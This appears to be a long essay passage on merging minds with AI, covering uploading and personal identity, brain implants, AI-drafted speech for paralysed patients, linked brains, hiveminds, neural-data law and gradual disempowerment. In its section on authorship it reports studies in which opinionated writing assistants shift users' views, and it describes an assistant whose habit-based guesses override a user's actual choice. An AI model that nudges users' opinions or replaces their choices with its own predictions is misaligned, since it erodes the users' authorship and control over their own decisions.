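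Chalmers then imagines the surgeons working faster, first over hours, then minutes, then seconds, and finally all at once. If speed makes no difference in principle, Dave survives instant replacement too, and the argument about DigiDave must be wrong. A pessimist could instead start from the claim that instant replacement kills Dave and conclude that slow replacement does too. Chalmers thinks the pessimist does better to say that the intermediate stages preserve Dave, just as a ship seems to remain the same ship if its owners replace the planks one at a time.

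David Chalmers doesn't claim to know whether an uploaded person would be the same person. He is "reasonably confident" that people would survive gradual uploading, but he would hesitate to undergo the destructive kind. His claim that gradual uploading is the safest kind is easier to defend, because it preserves the same memories and organisation as a scan and also keeps the person's history unbroken. But it could still be fatal. If a person is a living organism, replacing the brain with silicon and then discarding the body ends that person, however gradually it is done.

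### The fading qualia argument

A stream of consciousness can continue unbroken only if the replacement parts support consciousness. Chalmers (1995) argues in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* that they would. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks or how a headache feels.

The argument that a silicon duplicate of someone's brain would have experiences starts by supposing that it would feel nothing. Surgeons then replace the brain's neurons with silicon chips, one at a time, until it becomes that duplicate. Each chip responds to its neighbours exactly as the old neuron did, so the person's behaviour never changes. Under that assumption, experience is present at the start and absent at the end, so it must either vanish suddenly or fade.

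If experience vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron would wipe out a field of vivid experience, and surgeons could switch it on and off by swapping that neuron back and forth. Chalmers knows of no other law of nature with such an abrupt break. If experience faded instead, someone halfway through the replacement, whom Chalmers calls Joe, would misjudge his own experience. At a basketball game, Joe praises the bright red uniforms while seeing only a tepid pink, and complains of a throbbing headache while feeling a slight twinge. He is rational and attentive, yet wrong about everything he is experiencing. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes experience would neither vanish nor fade, and that the duplicate would be conscious. He offers this as a plausibility argument, not a proof.

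The philosopher John Searle imagined a patient who notices that he is going blind as chips replace his neurons. The patient wants to cry out, but hears his own voice say that he sees a red object. Chalmers replies that the patient's horror would need some physical basis. His remaining neurons are doing what they did when he looked at the object calmly, and nothing else in his head could support the belief that he is going blind.

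Other critics think Joe's mistake is less strange than Chalmers supposes. People with Anton syndrome, for example, are blind but insist they can see. Chalmers answers that their reasoning is impaired, whereas Joe's works normally. Ned Block objects that this assumes working like the original brain is enough to be healthy, which is close to the point in dispute. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, makes a similar objection to a companion argument, in which a switch alternates between a piece of brain and its silicon duplicate. He argues that if the front of the brain receives the same signals either way, introspection could easily miss a real change in experience.

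Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, denies that consciousness must either vanish suddenly or fade. Suppose admirers of Aristotle replace a bronze statue of him with gold, bit by bit. At some point there is no definite answer to whether the statue is still bronze, but it never becomes a statue of anyone else. If consciousness is a kind of brain activity, there might similarly be no definite answer to whether Joe is conscious. He would never definitely have a paler version of the original experience, so he would never be conscious but wrong about what he felt.

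Mogensen's reply requires borderline cases of consciousness, which Chalmers and many others find hard to accept, although the gradual evolution of humans from single cells gives some reason to expect them. It also requires each part of an experience to depend on the whole. Otherwise, surgeons who replaced only the neurons for vision might end Joe's experience of seeing but not of hearing, and he would again be wrong about what he experienced.

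The argument probably shifts the burden of proof onto people who think silicon could never be conscious, but it gives less support to people who want to merge with AI. It applies only to chips that do exactly what the neurons did, and nobody would merge with an AI to think exactly as before. Surgeons could install exact duplicates first and improve them later. The duplicates would then show that silicon can support consciousness, which would make it likely that the improved parts could too, but the argument wouldn't cover those parts because they would no longer be duplicates.

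### One person in stages

Suppose Maya has an implant that takes over 1 per cent of her memory and reasoning, then 50 per cent, then 99 per cent. At each stage, the tissue that used to do the work stops doing it. Then the rest of her brain and her body die, and the implant keeps running in a robot. The table covers the case in which the implant is conscious and preserves the memories and habits of thought it took over.

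| Account | 1% in the implant | 50% in the implant | 99% in the implant | Biological part dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living body | Maya | Maya | Maya | Maya is dead |
| Same brain | Maya | Unclear | Probably gone, unless the implant counts as part of her brain | Gone, with the same exception |
| Psychological continuity, with any cause | Maya | Maya | Maya | Maya |
| Pattern | Maya | Maya | Maya | Maya, as long as the pattern survives |
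| Parfit's reductionism | Maya | There may be no answer | There may be no answer | Perhaps not Maya, but what matters continues |

The bodily accounts therefore conflict about the 99 per cent stage. Maya's heart and lungs still work, so the organism is alive, but very little of the tissue she thought with is still in use. Her own opinion would not help decide between the accounts, because the implant would make her say she was Maya either way.

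An implant could also make up 99 per cent of a person's mind without replacing any of the brain. Suppose Maya's brain stays whole, and an AI adds 99 times as much memory and reasoning of its own. This is closer to what Musk describes. When her brain dies, everything she knew before the merger is lost unless the AI had absorbed it. What remains looks like the AI without Maya.

But if the extended mind thesis is right, the AI had become part of Maya's mind, and 99 per cent of that mind is still running. It developed from the earlier Maya in small steps, so a strict believer in psychological continuity might have to call it Maya even though it remembers nothing of her childhood. Parfit would have reason to disagree, because he also cares about connectedness, meaning direct links such as particular memories and intentions, and few of those would be left. Anyone considering such a merger should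 therefore ask what the implant would preserve of the person they are now, as well as how much of their thinking it would do.

### Copying the artificial part

Software is easy to copy, so the implant's contents might not stay unique. Suppose an engineer copies them into a second robot after Maya's body dies. Both robots remember her life, and within an hour they are having different thoughts. They cannot both be numerically identical to Maya, because they are not identical to each other.

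Many who believe in psychological continuity add that it must not branch. Maya would then cease to exist when the engineer made the copy, even though nobody touched the first implant. Others hold that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them. That probably favours the first implant, but the second robot might qualify as Maya merely because the engineer had destroyed the first implant.

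Parfit imagines surgeons transplanting each half of his brain into a different body. If only one transplant worked, he would survive. If both worked, each resulting person would have everything the sole survivor would have had. Parfit concludes that he would have lost nothing that matters, even though he couldn't be identical to both people. On this view, Maya should regard the copying as about as good as ordinary survival, although it would remain unsettled which of the two robots owned her house.

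A backup made while Maya was alive would raise Jake Sullivan's problem. If she left the clinic and died in an accident the next day, the backup could take over her work and comfort her friends. But unless Parfit is right, she would have good reason to fear the accident as much as if she had no backup. The backup copies that Moravec expected uploaded people to keep are therefore a doubtful protection against death.

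### Choosing without settling consciousness

Parfit argues that questions about consciousness concern real differences, such as whether an injured creature is in pain or feels nothing, even if the question of whether a future person is "me" is only a matter of wording. Someone who accepts everything he says about identity would still need to know whether the implant could feel anything.

If the implant couldn't be conscious, every verdict in the table that Maya survives her body's death would lose its value, because the machine would have her memories but experience nothing. The 50 and 99 per cent stages would also be dangerous if the implant had replaced tissue that consciousness requires. If Maya is a living organism, she dies with her body whether or not the implant is conscious. A copy, even a conscious one, is a second individual if the original is still alive.

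Trying out an implant, as Moravec's patient does with the button, would not settle the matter, because a perfect simulation would make the patient report that nothing had changed even if the simulation felt nothing. Chalmers says much the same of his own version of the experiment. He thinks everyone can predict its result, but he expects it would convince most people anyway.

Accepting a speech implant like Casey Harrell's requires no theory of identity, because the device records from working tissue and replaces none of it. A device that does the work of tissue already lost to disease also poses fairly little risk to identity, because it takes away nothing the patient still has. A prudent healthy person would accept only implants that leave the brain able to do its old work after removal, and would not count a backup as survival. Schneider takes a compatible position in Scientific American's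 *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*. She still considers herself a transhumanist and hopes for cures, longer lives and optional mental enhancement, but thinks uploading is ill-conceived.

The rule could reasonably change near the end of life. A dying patient like Jake would lose little if destructive uploading turned out to be death, while a healthy 30-year-old might lose 50 years. But a healthy person who follows the rule has to keep thinking with a biological brain, and so gives up the speed that Moravec and Chalmers would gain by replacing it.

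## How individuality could be lost

Someone who keeps a biological brain may survive a merger with AI and still lose much of their individuality. An AI might choose their words and actions, so that they were no longer the author of either. A link to other brains might blur the boundary between their thoughts and other people's. A company or government might read and alter their thoughts, leaving them without control over their own mind. Any of these losses can happen without the others. For example, a prisoner whose thoughts the police could read might still be the only author of those thoughts, and a couple who shared every sensation might be free of outside interference.

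### An implant that "became me"

One of the fullest accounts of feeling merged with a device comes from an Australian trial of an implant that predicted epileptic seizures. Electrodes on the surface of the brain recorded its activity, and software learned which patterns tended to come before each patient's seizures. A handheld unit warned the patient with a light or a sound, in time to take medication or get somewhere safe. Fifteen people received the implant, and Gilbert, Cook and colleagues interviewed six of them for *Embodiment and Estrangement* (2017).

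A woman identified as Patient 6 said her brain implant was "like an alien at first", but that in time "it was me, it became me". With it, she slept better, could bake and shower safely, and made decisions without worrying about what might happen next. She appears to be Rita Leggett, who had lived with severe epilepsy since she was three. *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* quotes Leggett as saying of herself and the device, "We became one." According to the Star-Telegram's *Tiny computer in woman’s brain changed her life*, she had to have the implant removed despite her objections when the company behind the trial failed. Researchers who interviewed her over six years reported lasting distress, which they linked to losing abilities the device had given her.

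Leggett's implant read her brain activity but put no thoughts in her head. Its warnings reached her through her eyes and ears, so she was less merged with it than the word "became" suggests. The AI predicted seizures, which she could not do unaided, and left every decision to her. If anything, she had more control over her life with the device than before. But she lost the ability to go on being the person she had become, because that depended on equipment she did not control.

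Patient 3 had the same kind of implant and hated it. She said it was "always beeping and always red", and it made her feel that she had no control over what she was going to do. She became depressed. Before the operation she had more or less pretended that her epilepsy didn't exist, and the warnings made that impossible. Patient 4 ignored the warnings. How a device feels therefore depends a great deal on the person, and six interviews are too few to show how common each reaction is.

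Whether a device feels like part of someone or alien to them is also weak evidence of whether it is making their choices. Gilbert and colleagues point out that patients may not notice that they have become estranged from themselves, and they consider Patient 6's sense that "nothing could stop me" a possibly distorted view of her abilities.

### Deep brain stimulation and the self

Deep brain stimulation is a harder test, because it acts on the brain directly and might change what a patient wants. Gilbert and colleagues describe an earlier study of 17 patients in which those who had felt most alienated by their illness before surgery felt most estranged from themselves afterwards. Farsight mentions a study of stimulation for depression in which patients reported estrangement and impulsive aggression that continued after surgeons had removed the implant. The stimulation may have changed their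 brains permanently, or something else may have been partly to blame.

Researchers disagree about how much of this to attribute to the device. Parkinson's disease and the drugs for it can also affect mood and judgement, and doctors often reduce those drugs after the operation, which makes the device's effects hard to isolate. According to *From technological closed-loop to human-machine trust*, a review by Klein and Ojemann found too little evidence to blame personality changes mainly on the technology. Gilbert himself became sceptical. He, Viaña and Ineichen searched more than 1,500 articles for *Deflating the “DBS causes personality changes” bubble* and found that many ethicists discussed such changes but very few studies had measured them.

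That is a good reason to distrust any general claim that stimulation turns people into someone else, but it doesn't show that this never happens. *Neurotechnology*, a review of the ethical issues, treats extreme cases as rare and calls for more attention to subtle changes. It also notes that patients may have to get used to switching between different states of their personality, since a button turns the stimulator on and off.

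Leentjens and colleagues reported an extreme case in 2004. A Dutch man with Parkinson's disease could move well with his brain stimulator on, but it made him manic and reckless. With it off, he was calm and competent to decide, but bedridden. His doctors asked him to choose while it was off, and he chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital. Asking him then was sensible because the stimulation could not have produced his answer. Doctors could use the same safeguard with other devices, but only if the patient can still think clearly without the device, which would rule out someone whose implant did half their reasoning.

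### When software helps to choose the action

An AI can also affect authorship when a person is only trying to move a cursor. In *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025), researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested an AI "copilot" that inferred what participants wearing a cap of electrodes were trying to do and helped them do it. With the copilot, a paralysed participant hit targets at 3.9 times his previous rate. He could also direct a robotic arm to move blocks to new places, which he could not do without the copilot.

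For someone who can't move, this is a large gain, and the goal was still his. But better accuracy does not always mean more control. Suppose a woman wants tea nine times out of ten and coffee the rest of the time, and a decoder reads her choice correctly 80 per cent of the time. An assistant combines the decoder's signal with a record of her past choices. In 100 requests, the signal will point to coffee about 26 times, eight because she wants coffee and 18 because the decoder has misread a request for tea. Tea is the better guess even when the signal points to coffee, so the assistant always brings tea. This raises accuracy from 80 to 90 per cent, but she can no longer get coffee.

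A designer could fix this by making the assistant prompt the user when the signal and the habit disagree, though this takes time. A hit rate is therefore an incomplete measure of such systems. Researchers would also need to report how often a person succeeds in doing something the software didn't predict, because the person matters most in those choices.

### Whose words they are

Bradford Smith, the third person to receive Neuralink's implant, has ALS and cannot speak. He told FOX 29's *3rd Neuralink brain implant patient able to communicate despite non-verbal ALS* that the hardest thing about the disease is thinking faster than he can type. So he and Neuralink's engineers made a chat application that listens to a conversation and offers him replies written by Grok. A synthetic copy of his old voice can read them out. In *Nonverbal Neuralink Patient Is Using Brain Implant and Grok to Generate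 Replies*, Tangermann quotes Smith on the arrangement: "I am responsible for the content, but I used AI to draft."

Casey Harrell's speech implant also uses a language model, but only to recover a sentence he is already trying to say, so the result can be compared with what he meant. He produced more than 183,000 sentences, according to PsyPost's *Unprecedented brain implant allows paralyzed man to completely control his computer*. If the share he rated only "mostly correct" held throughout, he accepted roughly 48,000 that differed somewhat from what he meant. Smith may not have decided what to say before Grok's suggestions appear, so there may be no intended sentence to compare them with.

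A small choice can determine everything that matters about a message if the options include what the person wants to say, so measuring his contribution in bits can understate it. If the application offers four replies of 20 words each, choosing one takes two bits, while the reply itself contains about 100 by Shannon's estimate. On that count, Grok supplied 98 per cent of the message. But someone who says yes to a proposal of marriage conveys only one bit, and the answer is entirely theirs.

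If Smith can pick one of Grok's suggested replies in three seconds but needs two minutes to compose his own while a friend waits, he has a strong reason to accept one that is only close to what he means. Over thousands of conversations, his friends could form a slightly different picture of him, shaped by the pleasant replies Grok tends to produce. The copied voice makes this harder to notice because his own sentences and Grok's sound the same.

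The suggestions may also change what people think. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to favour one side. They argued for that side more often, and their opinions in a later survey had shifted towards it. A person may come to agree with a suggested sentence by reading it, so approving the sentence is weaker evidence of authorship than it seems.

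A completed sentence seems to remain the speaker's own if it says what they already meant, or if they accepted it because it fitted views they already held and could easily have rejected it. Harrell's corrected sentences easily meet this test. Smith's drafts can meet it too, much as a politician can mean what they say in a speech that an aide wrote. Replies that a system sent without first showing them to Smith would not meet it, even if he had agreed to take responsibility for them.

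van Balen, van Grunsven and colleagues (2026), in *What is It Like to Communicate While Locked-In?*, object that research on these interfaces concentrates on speed and accuracy and so misses why communication matters to people who can't move or speak. An application that generates replies could do very well on speed while leaving out what the person most wanted, which was for someone to know them. Smith's delay in typing is also a real barrier to that, though, and he is better placed than anyone else to decide which loss is worse.

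### What passes between linked brains

People might lose their separateness if their thoughts flowed directly into one another. No experiment has come close to this. In *BrainNet*, Jiang, Stocco and colleagues (2018) linked five groups of three people to play a game like Tetris. In each group, two "Senders" could see the whole screen, while the "Receiver", who decided whether to rotate the falling block, couldn't see the gap it had to fill.

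A Sender who wanted the block rotated looked at a light flashing 17 times a second, and one who didn't looked at a light flashing 15 times a second. Electrodes on the scalp picked up the matching rhythm in the brain. For a "yes", a magnetic pulse to the back of the Receiver's head produced a brief impression of light, and for a "no" the Receiver saw nothing. The Receiver then used the same two lights to choose whether to rotate the block. The Senders saw the result and could send a correction before the block landed. The groups got an average of 13 out of 16 trials right, while guessing would give about half.

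The researchers also made one Sender in each group unreliable by reversing that person's messages in ten of the 16 trials, and the Receivers gradually learned to favour the other Sender. They calculated mutual information, which measures how much one person's decisions reveal about another's. Out of a maximum of one bit per decision, the reliable Senders averaged 0.336 bits and the unreliable ones 0.051.

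Nobody in this experiment experienced another person's thought. Each Receiver saw a flash and knew from the rules of the game what it meant. The Receivers also remained separate enough from the Senders to judge which of them to trust. Jiang and colleagues call their work a step towards a "social network" of brains, which describes it better than a joining of minds would, because people in a social network are still separate individuals.

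They also describe a more troubling experiment on rats. Pais-Vieira and colleagues implanted electrodes that read from and stimulated the animals' brains, and linked several rats to solve computational problems together, including one based on weather data. The rats knew nothing about the task or each other's part in it. Their brains were used as parts of someone else's calculation, but their experiences did not blend. A person could in principle be used the same way without feeling any less separate from other people.

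### The Hogan twins

The conjoined twins Krista and Tatiana Hogan have a much closer connection between their brains than any laboratory has produced. A bridge of tissue joins their thalami, the structures that relay most sensory signals to the rest of the brain. Susan Dominus visited them for *Could Conjoined Twins Share a Mind?* (2011), in the New York Times Magazine. Their family told her that Krista likes ketchup and Tatiana doesn't. They said they learned this when Krista was eating ketchup and Tatiana tried to scrape it off her own tongue.

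If the story is accurate, one twin can taste what the other eats and still dislike something her sister enjoys. Dominus noticed that each girl said "I", and she never heard either of them say "we". Sharing sensations does not seem to have given them the same preferences or a single point of view. Scientists have published little formal testing of what the twins share, so most of the evidence comes from their family, doctors and visitors. Adults who were suddenly connected might also find it much harder than the twins do to tell whose sensation was whose.

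The case suggests that people could share a good deal of experience without losing their individuality. Individuality may depend more on having separate plans and decisions. Two people who both taste ketchup can disagree about it, but if they could only form one intention between them, it would be hard to say in what sense two people were still deciding.

### The defence of the hivemind

The philosophers Danaher and Petersen accept that some technologies might go that far, and argue in *In Defence of the Hivemind Society* that this could be desirable. They define a hivemind in the broad sense as any group whose members together form a further agent that matters morally, which might already include a close couple or a company. In the narrow sense, the members have dissolved into the group, and nobody could recover them as separate individuals. Danaher and Petersen also distinguish rational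 unity, in which a group shares beliefs, desires and intentions, from phenomenological unity, in which its members share experiences. Both come in degrees, and the Hogan twins appear to share experiences more than reasoning.

Danaher and Petersen first argue for keeping an open mind. Moral views have changed enormously, and a typical European man of the late 1700s would have defended slavery. Present beliefs about the importance of the individual might also be mistaken. They then give positive reasons to want a hivemind:

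- People want intimacy, and separate minds always leave some barrier between them.
- Large problems increasingly need groups that reason well together, as modern science does.
- Morality asks people to be impartial, and a sense of being separate makes them favour themselves.
- A life can gain meaning by becoming part of something larger, which might also outlive any single body.

Christine Korsgaard raised one of the main objections in a reply to Parfit, before the paper was written. She argued that a human body can do only one thing at a time, so whatever goes on inside it has to settle on a single plan. In her view, this makes each person a single agent regardless of the metaphysics of identity. Tim Christie adds that humans are biologically separate organisms. He thinks the morality of a fully merged society would be so different that people can hardly imagine it, let alone judge it.

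Danaher and Petersen reply that both objections depend on present technology, as Korsgaard and Christie admit. If bodies could share control, the practical need for one agent per body would disappear. This is a fair answer, but they are less convincing when they cite the philosopher Galen Strawson, who says he feels no strong connection to his past or future selves. His report is no evidence that he finds it hard to tell his own decisions from other people's.

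Danaher and Petersen's positive arguments also support much less than a narrow hivemind. Scientists in a good laboratory can solve problems together and achieve rational unity while remaining individuals with separate lives. Intimacy seems to require another person. Danaher and Petersen dispute this, but they also suggest that members might keep some sense of individuality, which would make the group a hivemind only in the broad sense.

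Danaher and Petersen suggest that a hivemind could be seen as a larger individual, and that much of what people value about individuality would therefore carry over to it. But the vices of individuality, such as selfishness, might carry over too. A hivemind of a million people would have no reason to favour one member over another, but it could still favour itself over everyone outside it, with far more power than any selfish person has.

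They insist that joining must be voluntary, which answers the worry that past attempts to put the group first led to mass suffering. They compare consent to a merger that dissolves the self with consent to euthanasia. That comparison is honest, but it undermines the promise of a longer life, because a person who no longer exists does not benefit from the group's survival. For partial mergers, they want members to be free to leave. This freedom would be real only if enough of the original person remained to want to leave, which would become less likely the longer someone shared their desires with the group. Their advice to try moderate forms first is sensible, but a trial would need a long period of separation before the person decided whether to continue.

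The ethicist David Lyreskog suggests that people's sense of identity, agency and responsibility becomes more muddled as links between minds become more direct and run in more directions. If four people with linked minds decided together to commit fraud, a court might be unable to determine who proposed it or who could have stopped it. Companies already create this problem, but investigators can at least read their emails and question their staff separately.

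People could also become less distinct without any link between brains, by relying on the same AI. Doshi and Hauser (2024) gave some writers story ideas from a language model. Readers rated the resulting stories better on average, but the stories were more alike than those written without AI. If millions of implant users had the same model finishing their sentences, they might express more similar ideas, even though their experiences remained separate.

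### Access to thoughts

Control over one's mind includes being able to keep a thought private. Neural data (information recorded from the nervous system) can reveal more than the person intended to share. Mondaq's *You Read My Mind* says such data may expose emotions, mental well-being and intentions, and gives hypothetical examples of advertisers, schools and police using it.

Present devices are far from reading everything. Tang and colleagues (2023) trained a decoder on brain scans of people listening to about 16 hours of stories each, and it could then recover the gist of a new story. It failed on people it hadn't been trained on and when listeners resisted, for instance by naming animals in their heads. These results are reassuring about secret mind-reading, but both protections depend on technical limits that might not last. Neuralink has already moved a model for decoding movement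 from one participant to another with few changes.

Brain implants can pick up some private speech. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (2025), Kunz and colleagues found that words people only imagined saying produced signals similar to those of attempted speech, though weaker. In some tasks, a decoder could detect counting that nobody had asked the participants to say aloud. To protect privacy, the researchers trained one decoder to ignore inner speech and built another that stayed off until the person imagined an unusual password, which it recognised more than 98 per cent of the time. Both safeguards work well, but they depend on the device's manufacturer choosing to use them, and users have no independent way to check that it has.

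Employers could pressure workers to give access to data about their brains. Johnson (2026), in *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?*, describes companies, unions and lawmakers in California competing to shape the rules on how such data can be used. A worker who formally agrees to wear a sensor that measures attention may still have little choice if refusing means losing the job.

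### Manipulation through stimulation

Brain stimulation can change a person's mood within seconds. Gilbert's *The psychological impacts of implantable brain-computer interfaces on human agency and autonomy* quotes a 1999 report on a woman whose doctors were testing electrodes for her Parkinson's disease. At one setting, she began to cry, talked about guilt and hopelessness, and said, "I'm falling down in my head." She was alert throughout, and when asked about pain, she said she was fed up with life. Her despair lifted within about 90 seconds once the doctors turned off the current.

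The doctors in the 1999 case caused the woman's despair by accident, and their electrodes were too crude to make her support a political party. But a manipulator might not need to implant a belief. A device that made someone slightly anxious whenever they read criticism of a company, and slightly content when they stopped, could teach them to avoid such criticism. They might then give sincere reasons for no longer being interested. The woman also explained her despair in terms of her life rather than the electric current, which suggests that people may supply reasons for feelings that have an external cause.

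This kind of manipulation would require reliable control over mood and a device that could detect what the person was reading. Closed-loop stimulators already respond to signals from the brain, so simple versions of the parts exist, but nobody has shown that they can steer opinions.

### Whether a dictatorship could become permanent

Jack Rafferty's *A new x-risk factor* (2020) applies these worries to the survival of governments. An x-risk, or existential risk, threatens to cause human extinction or permanently destroy humanity's potential. A worldwide dictatorship that could never fall would count as one. Rafferty (2021) stresses that brain-computer interfaces would raise this risk by stimulating brains as well as by expanding surveillance.

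Dictatorships usually end when a foreign power defeats them, when their own people or officers overthrow them, or when a leader dies and the successors fight. A worldwide regime would have no foreign enemies. If it could also detect plots while they were still only thoughts, and use brain stimulation to punish disloyal thoughts or reward loyal ones, it would have much less to fear from its own subjects.

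The argument depends on devices that are cheap, precise, able to write as well as read, and implanted in a large share of the population. Medicine and regulation may never bring this about. At 20,000 operations a year, Neuralink's target for 2031, it would take 2,500 years to reach everyone in a country of 50 million people. A government that ordered brain surgery for everyone would give people a strong reason to revolt before it could carry out the plan. A non-surgical device would remove much of this obstacle, but no existing one is nearly precise enough.

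However, a dictator would not have to implant everyone. Coups come from generals, ministers and security chiefs, and 20,000 operations would cover many of them in a year. The dictator could control the rest of the population with ordinary surveillance through phones and cameras. Implants are therefore more plausible as a way to control senior officials than the whole population.

Rafferty's argument gives good reason to think that implants could make a dictatorship last far longer, but "permanent" is a much stronger claim. If a regime has a 5 per cent chance of falling in any year, its chance of lasting a century is less than 1 per cent. If implants cut the yearly risk to 0.5 per cent, the chance of lasting a century rises to about 61 per cent, but the chance of lasting a thousand years is still below 1 per cent. To make the dictatorship permanent, implants would have to keep the yearly risk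 close to zero despite equipment failures, sabotage and quarrels among the people who ran the system.

### What the law covers

Lawmakers have mostly treated the problem as one of data. The rules vary widely in force.

| Measure | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| UNESCO recommendation (2025) | Neurotechnology in general; calls for explicit consent, and warns against monitoring workers and against non-medical use in children | It is not binding, so each government decides what to do |
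| Chile's constitution (amended 2021) | Brain activity and the information drawn from it | Ordinary laws have to supply the details |
| Colorado (2024) | Data from the brain, spinal cord and other nerves | It covers only data that someone uses, or means to use, for identification |
| California (2025) | Data from the same sources; people can limit how companies use it | It excludes conclusions about the mind that come from other kinds of data |
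| Montana (2025) | Adds neural data to a law on genetic privacy and requires consent | It governs how companies handle data, not what a device does to the brain |
| Connecticut (2026) | Data from the brain and spinal cord, which companies need consent to process | It leaves out signals from other nerves, such as those a wristband records |
| MIND Act (proposed in the US Senate in 2025) | Would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) study neural data and recommend rules | It would not itself limit what companies do |

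In 2023 Chile's Supreme Court relied on the amendment to order the American company Emotiv to delete brain data it had collected from Guido Girardi, a former senator, through a headset he had bought. Girardi had helped to bring about the amendment, so he was better prepared than most customers to bring such a case, but it shows that a court can apply such a right against a foreign firm.

According to Mondaq, ten American states have drafted bills on neural data and four have passed them. Colorado's law has a large gap because it covers neural data only when it is used for identification. The law would cover a company that used a headset's recordings to recognise the headset's owner, but might not cover one that used the same recordings only to estimate mood.

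The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. Antonopoulos explains in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive uses of neural data, but only case by case, and that it cannot regulate medical devices, which are the FDA's responsibility. The FTC would find it harder to pursue a company that disclosed an intrusive practice than one that lied about it.

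Another federal bill, the SECURE Data Act, could weaken the state laws. House Republicans introduced it in April 2026, and it would override state laws that relate to its provisions, according to National Law Review's *One Nation, One Privacy Law* (2026). It would apply mainly to companies that have revenue of at least $25 million and handle the data of more than 200,000 Americans a year, or that handle the data of 100,000 and make a quarter of their revenue from selling data. An implant maker with a few thousand users could fall below both thresholds. If courts read the override broadly, such a company might escape the state rules without coming under the federal ones. The bill also exempts government bodies, the subject of Rafferty's argument.

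Data laws do little to protect authorship. None of the American measures would require anyone to tell Smith's listeners which words Grok wrote, or stop a model from nudging his replies towards its maker's views. They also leave it unclear who owns an AI that does part of someone's thinking. *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech* raises the same question about devices that have become part of a person, and argues that implants without a medical purpose should wait until scientists understand their effects on the mind. A moratorium would protect healthy people from risks they have no medical reason to take. Patients would still depend on the FDA, which checks whether a device is safe and works as intended. A device that slightly changed its user's opinions could pass both tests.

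## Four ways people could become obsolete

People could become obsolete in four ways, and merging with AI would protect them from one at most. A translator with an AI implant, for example, might lose her work because agencies stop hiring human translators, merged or not. Younger translators might get better implants than hers. The company that made her implant might close, leaving nobody to repair it. Or she might keep her job while the AI did all the translating and her knowledge of French no longer mattered. Merging might delay the loss of her work to machines, but it would expose her to the other three dangers, two of which cannot happen to someone without an implant.

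### When institutions no longer need people

The historian Yuval Noah Harari uses the phrase "useless class" for people who are unemployable, not just unemployed. In *Homo Deus* he argues that economies and governments may stop placing much value on people with no economic or military use. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how this could happen without any AI seizing power or making a sudden leap in ability.

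Kulveit and colleagues begin by observing that economies, cultures and governments now serve people fairly well, for two reasons. People steer them deliberately by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human work and thought, so they eventually collapse if they neglect basic human needs. The researchers think this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

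Customers can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas all gain by supplying it, and the customers have money mainly because they do useful work too. Wages make up about 60 per cent of the American economy and consumer spending about 70 per cent. If AI did the work, most of the money would no longer go to workers, and companies would have less reason to make what workers want. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would likewise have little incentive to represent its citizens.

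Companies would have strong reasons to replace people even if nobody wanted it to happen. A firm that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to faster rivals. Training a person takes years, whereas a firm can copy an AI for the price of the computing. Minimum wages and social security contributions apply only to human staff. Students and employers would also stop investing in skills they expected AI to take over, which would leave people less able to compete with it. The companies that profited could then use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, making the change harder to reverse.

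People could lose economic power without becoming poor. If an economy grew tenfold while consumer spending rose by half, people could buy more than before, but their share of total spending would fall from 70 per cent to about 10. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, because people would live well while losing their say in what the economy was for. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems would outbid people for land and energy until many people struggled to afford necessities.

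Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include feedback that worsens the problem but leave out feedback that would slow it down. People act on what they expect, as when depositors who fear a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Workers who expected to lose their influence might organise against AI well before they lost it. Jedlička thinks some of the most serious disruption may come from how people react to the expected arrival of very advanced AI, not only from the technology itself.

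This is a good objection to the idea of a slow decline that hardly anyone resists. It is a weaker reason to think that people would keep their influence, since they might lose the conflict, and Jedlička claims only that more futures are possible than these scenarios allow. Timing would matter a great deal, because a strike works while the employer still needs the strikers. Workers who waited until AI could replace them would have little left to bargain with.

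Merging would prevent this kind of obsolescence only if institutions needed merged people for something an AI could not do alone, and the experiments on human-AI teams give little reason to expect that need to last. Merging might delay obsolescence for as long as a human and an AI together did better than an AI alone, but in the meantime it could make matters worse for people who had not merged. If 1 per cent of the population had merged and did nearly all the work that still required a human, a government would depend on that 1 per cent and could neglect the rest.

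### When better enhancements come along

Sparrow (2019), in *Yesterday's Child*, argues that supporters of genetic enhancement need to assume the technology will improve quickly, because nobody can yet edit an embryo to make a healthy child more capable and the subject is otherwise not urgent. But if it does improve quickly, children conceived in 2035 will have significantly better enhancements than those conceived in 2030, and children conceived in 2040 will have better ones still. Effective genetic enhancement has to happen at the embryo stage, so a child conceived in 2030 becomes "yesterday's child" and can never catch up.

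Sparrow expects employers to prefer the newest cohort for a few years and then move on to the next. Parents who chose the best available genes would find their child inferior, by their own standards, to younger children. An earlier paper, *Enhancement and Obsolescence* (Sparrow, 2015), suggests that the 20 or 30 years in which people are now at their peak relative to others could shrink to two or three years in their early twenties. Sparrow distinguishes this from ageing, which happens to everyone in the same way, and from having outdated skills, which people can remedy by retraining. Medical treatment also differs, because a treatment that restores someone's health has succeeded even if doctors later find a better one.

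His deepest worry is that people whose genes went out of date, as products do, would come to see themselves as products.

The philosopher Julian Savulescu, who supports enhancement, answers with an example in *Rational Freedom and Six Mistakes of a Bioconservative*. He imagines that his parents could have edited his genes so that he lived to 160 instead of 80, but that a law forbade it because children edited ten years later would live to 320 and leave him obsolete. He says he would be furious at losing 80 good years for that reason. He traces much of the problem to envy, which he thinks education or other measures could reduce.

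The example is convincing because someone who lives to 160 loses nothing when another person lives to 320. It works less well for intelligence, which people value partly because it helps them win jobs and university places. One person's gain in intelligence can therefore be another's loss, even if nobody feels envious. Sparrow adds that people who wanted greater intelligence purely for its own sake would still suffer when smarter competitors arrived.

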